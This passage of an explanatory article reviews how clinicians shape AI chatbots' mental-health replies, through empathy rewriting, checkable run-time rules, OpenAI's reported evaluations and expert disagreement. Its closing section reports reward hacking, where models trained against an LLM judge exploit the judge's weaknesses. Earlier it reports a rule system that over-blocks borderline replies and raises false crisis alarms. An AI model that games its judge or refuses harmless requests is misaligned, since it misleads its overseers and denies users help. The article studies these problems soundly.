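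A classifier that was about 80% accurate supplied the empathy scores. Six graduate students in clinical psychology rewrote 180 replies, but the researchers used the rewrites only for testing.

The model raised the classifier's score by an average of 1.64 points, compared with 1.21 for the next-best system. But the clinical psychology students preferred the experts' rewrites to the model's about 80% to 90% of the time. The classifier's score evidently didn't measure much of what makes a reply empathic.

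The model often kept the peer's own words. One peer had written "I feel the same" to someone who felt that nobody cared about their existence. The model added a sentence before it about how hard it is to find people who can relate, but the disclosure itself still came from a real person.

### Rules that check each reply

Experts can also leave the model unchanged and use rules to control what reaches the user. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) developed four of these rules in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. The team drafted them from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them. The trainees also labelled which rules applied to each of 94 user messages. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

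| Rule | Messages on which both agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, include a recognised crisis resource | 80 of 94 | 0.59 |
| If the problem is at least moderately severe, refer the person to a licensed professional | 76 of 94 | 0.50 |
| Never give a dose or instructions for taking a medication named in the reply | 93 of 94 | 0.88 |
| In talk of self-harm or disordered eating, never give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour | 85 of 94 | 0.72 |

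The high kappa for medication is less secure than it looks, because the rule applied to only about five messages.

When the system runs, Llama 3.3 answers fifteen factual questions about the conversation, such as how distressed the person is. A text search checks whether the reply contains the American emergency numbers 988 or 911. Fixed rules then pass the reply, add a line recommending professional help, or replace the reply with a standard message. The researchers checked the rules for consistency in advance with a theorem-proving program, so the same facts always produce the same decision.

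An LLM judge given the same rules was less consistent with the facts than the rule system. It called for adding a crisis resource to 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. The same model correctly identified the resource in 54 of those 55 replies when asked directly whether they had one. But the judge raised false crisis alarms for only 28% of messages that needed no crisis resource, compared with 48% for the rule system.

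These false alarms come partly from a policy of assuming the worst whenever the model can't determine a fact. The researchers chose this policy, and the clinicians agreed to keep it after seeing its drawbacks. On 500 borderline health questions, the system blocked 16% of replies after a revision to the rules and questions, up from 6%. It left only 56 replies unchanged. Lyu and colleagues say the system isn't ready for users.

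The rules also cover only what they list. In the invented thread, "Push through" doesn't name a drug, so it satisfies the medication rule. If the system rated the woman's distress as moderate, she would still receive that advice, with a line recommending professional help underneath. The therapist's safer reply refers her to her prescriber but gives no crisis number, so the system would replace it if it couldn't determine whether she was in danger.

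### What the laboratories report

Large AI companies use experts in several of these ways at once. Clinicians wrote ideal answers for a ChatGPT update that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October 2025. They also rated and analysed the model's answers and advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and OpenAI reports their ratings alongside automated test results.

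| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Answers that met OpenAI's guidelines in automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | From 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | From 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | From 50% to 97% |

The two columns use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The gap between the columns is still large. In the first row, the automated tests imply that undesired answers fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. These tests measure compliance with guides that OpenAI also used to teach the model, so the clinicians' smaller figures are probably a better measure of clinical quality.

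OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to another. Clinicians helped decide when the system should create a note and how long the model should consider it. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across several. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still failed.

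Later updates can undo such gains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports tests in which a simulated user pressured the model in long conversations about self-harm. The share of the model's messages that broke OpenAI's policy had fallen to 3.3% in June but was 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, but saw no increase in bad responses in experiments with real users.

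Companies also lack a common standard. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition of companies and other groups, reports wide agreement that suicide and self-harm are a key challenge for AI systems, but little on how to handle them. In September 2026, OpenAI took a step towards shared tests by publishing MentalHealthBench, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday problems as well as emergencies.

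### How much did experts do by hand?

| Project | Work by experts | Automated work |
|---|---|---|
| PsychoCounsel-Preference | Helped write the principles; ranked a sample of 200 pairs | Wrote every answer and labelled 36,653 pairs |
| TherapyGym | Rated 116 conversations to test the judge and 40 to test the model | Scored 17,920 training conversations |
| TalkLife rewriting | Wrote 180 test examples and compared rewrites | Scored 3.33 million exchanges for empathy |
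| Run-time rules | Finalised four rules and labelled 94 messages | Answered fifteen questions about each conversation |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Wrote ideal answers and reviewed over 1,800 responses | Graded more than 3,000 test conversations |

Cost explains only part of this division of labour. Zhang and colleagues paid each therapist $1,500, at about $60 an hour. If each therapist judged 400 pairs and scored 100 single answers, that is $3 per item. At that rate, having one therapist label the whole dataset would have cost about $110,000, which is a lot for a university team but little for a large AI company. TherapyGym's main training run cost about $700, including $576 for the LLM judge but not the practitioners' time.

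### When experts disagree

Paying for more expert labels doesn't help much if the next expert would have labelled the answers differently. To compare agreement across projects, one has to allow for chance, as kappa does:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If about half the answers that OpenAI's clinicians judged were desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and their 71% to 77% agreement would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. With chance agreement also at 50%, the therapists' 87% agreement on PsychoCounsel-Preference would correspond to a kappa of 0.74, partly because close pairs had been removed. In TherapyGym, agreement on a similar measure averaged 0.52, ranging from 0.23 for guided discovery (helping patients reach their own conclusions) to 0.72 for the use of time.

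Disagreement between experts is older than chatbots. The original study of the cognitive therapy scale, which used human therapists' sessions, found a reliability of 0.59. This disagreement limits what training can achieve, because a model that copied one of OpenAI's clinicians perfectly would still seem wrong to another about a quarter of the time.

Each research team worked around the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues discarded close pairs. Huang and colleagues dropped the two skills with the poorest agreement, although one of them, guided discovery, is a central part of CBT. Lyu and colleagues used the more experienced clinician's label for 52 of their 94 messages, then repeated their analysis with the other clinician's labels and found that none of the conclusions changed direction.

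These solutions are reasonable, but they remove the hard cases or let one person decide them. A developer could instead keep both experts' labels and train the model to be firm where the experts agree, such as on never giving doses, and more tentative where they disagree.

### One school's standards

A rating scale can also make one kind of therapy look like the only good kind. Huang and colleagues tested their judge on 133 counselling sessions by human clinicians. The high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 on the 11 skills, compared with 0.61 for the trained model. But the sessions demonstrate motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out a client's own reasons to change, and they scored only 0.16 for setting an agenda and 0.14 for homework. The gap therefore doesn't show that the small model is the better therapist.

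The scale did separate the high-quality sessions from the low-quality ones on every skill, including interpersonal effectiveness (0.69 against 0.25), so it captures some of what good therapists of different schools have in common. An explicit scale is also easier to criticise and replace than a clinician's unexplained preference. Huang and colleagues plan to add other therapies.

PsychoCounsel-Preference, by contrast, takes three of its seven principles from a client-centred approach, which values self-exploration and autonomy. A developer who combined its preference pairs with TherapyGym's reward could teach a model both to follow the client's lead and to impose a structure.

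### Learning to please the judge

Training against a judge can also teach a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call *reward hacking*. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on their fixed set of pairs, the models' win rate against GPT-4o rose and then fell, which they regard as a sign of reward hacking. Training on the models' own new answers was more stable.

Their reward model may also have learned GPT-4o's preferences better than the therapists'. It agreed with GPT-4o's labels on about 98% of the test pairs, while the therapists agreed with those labels on 88.5% of the pairs they checked. These figures come from different samples, but a reward model is unlikely to learn the therapists' objections from labels that don't reflect them.

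Huang and colleagues tested for the problem more directly. They added CBT jargon to 320 conversations, and the judge's score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Longer replies didn't raise it either. Two other LLM judges also preferred the trained model. An outside clinician rated 20 sessions without knowing which model had produced them, and the average score was 0.19 before training and 0.69 after. These checks make it unlikely that crude tricks explain the trained model's higher scores, though the researchers acknowledge that subtler ones might. Every test used simulated patients, so nobody knows whether real people would find the trained model more helpful.

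### What experts might leave out

The seven principles and the cognitive therapy scale give no specific credit for practical knowledge from living with a problem. If physicians wrote or ranked all the training answers, a model might never learn the carer's tip about high door locks in Ni and colleagues' study. None of these projects measured this loss.

Developers can bring in such practical knowledge by widening the group of experts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The association is consulting people who have had thoughts of suicide or self-harm, as well as clinicians and researchers, on how Claude should handle conversations about these subjects. Anthropic intends to use their guidance in training and evaluation. For questions about dementia, a developer could ask carers to write the advice about locks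 and daily routines, and have a clinician check anything about medication.
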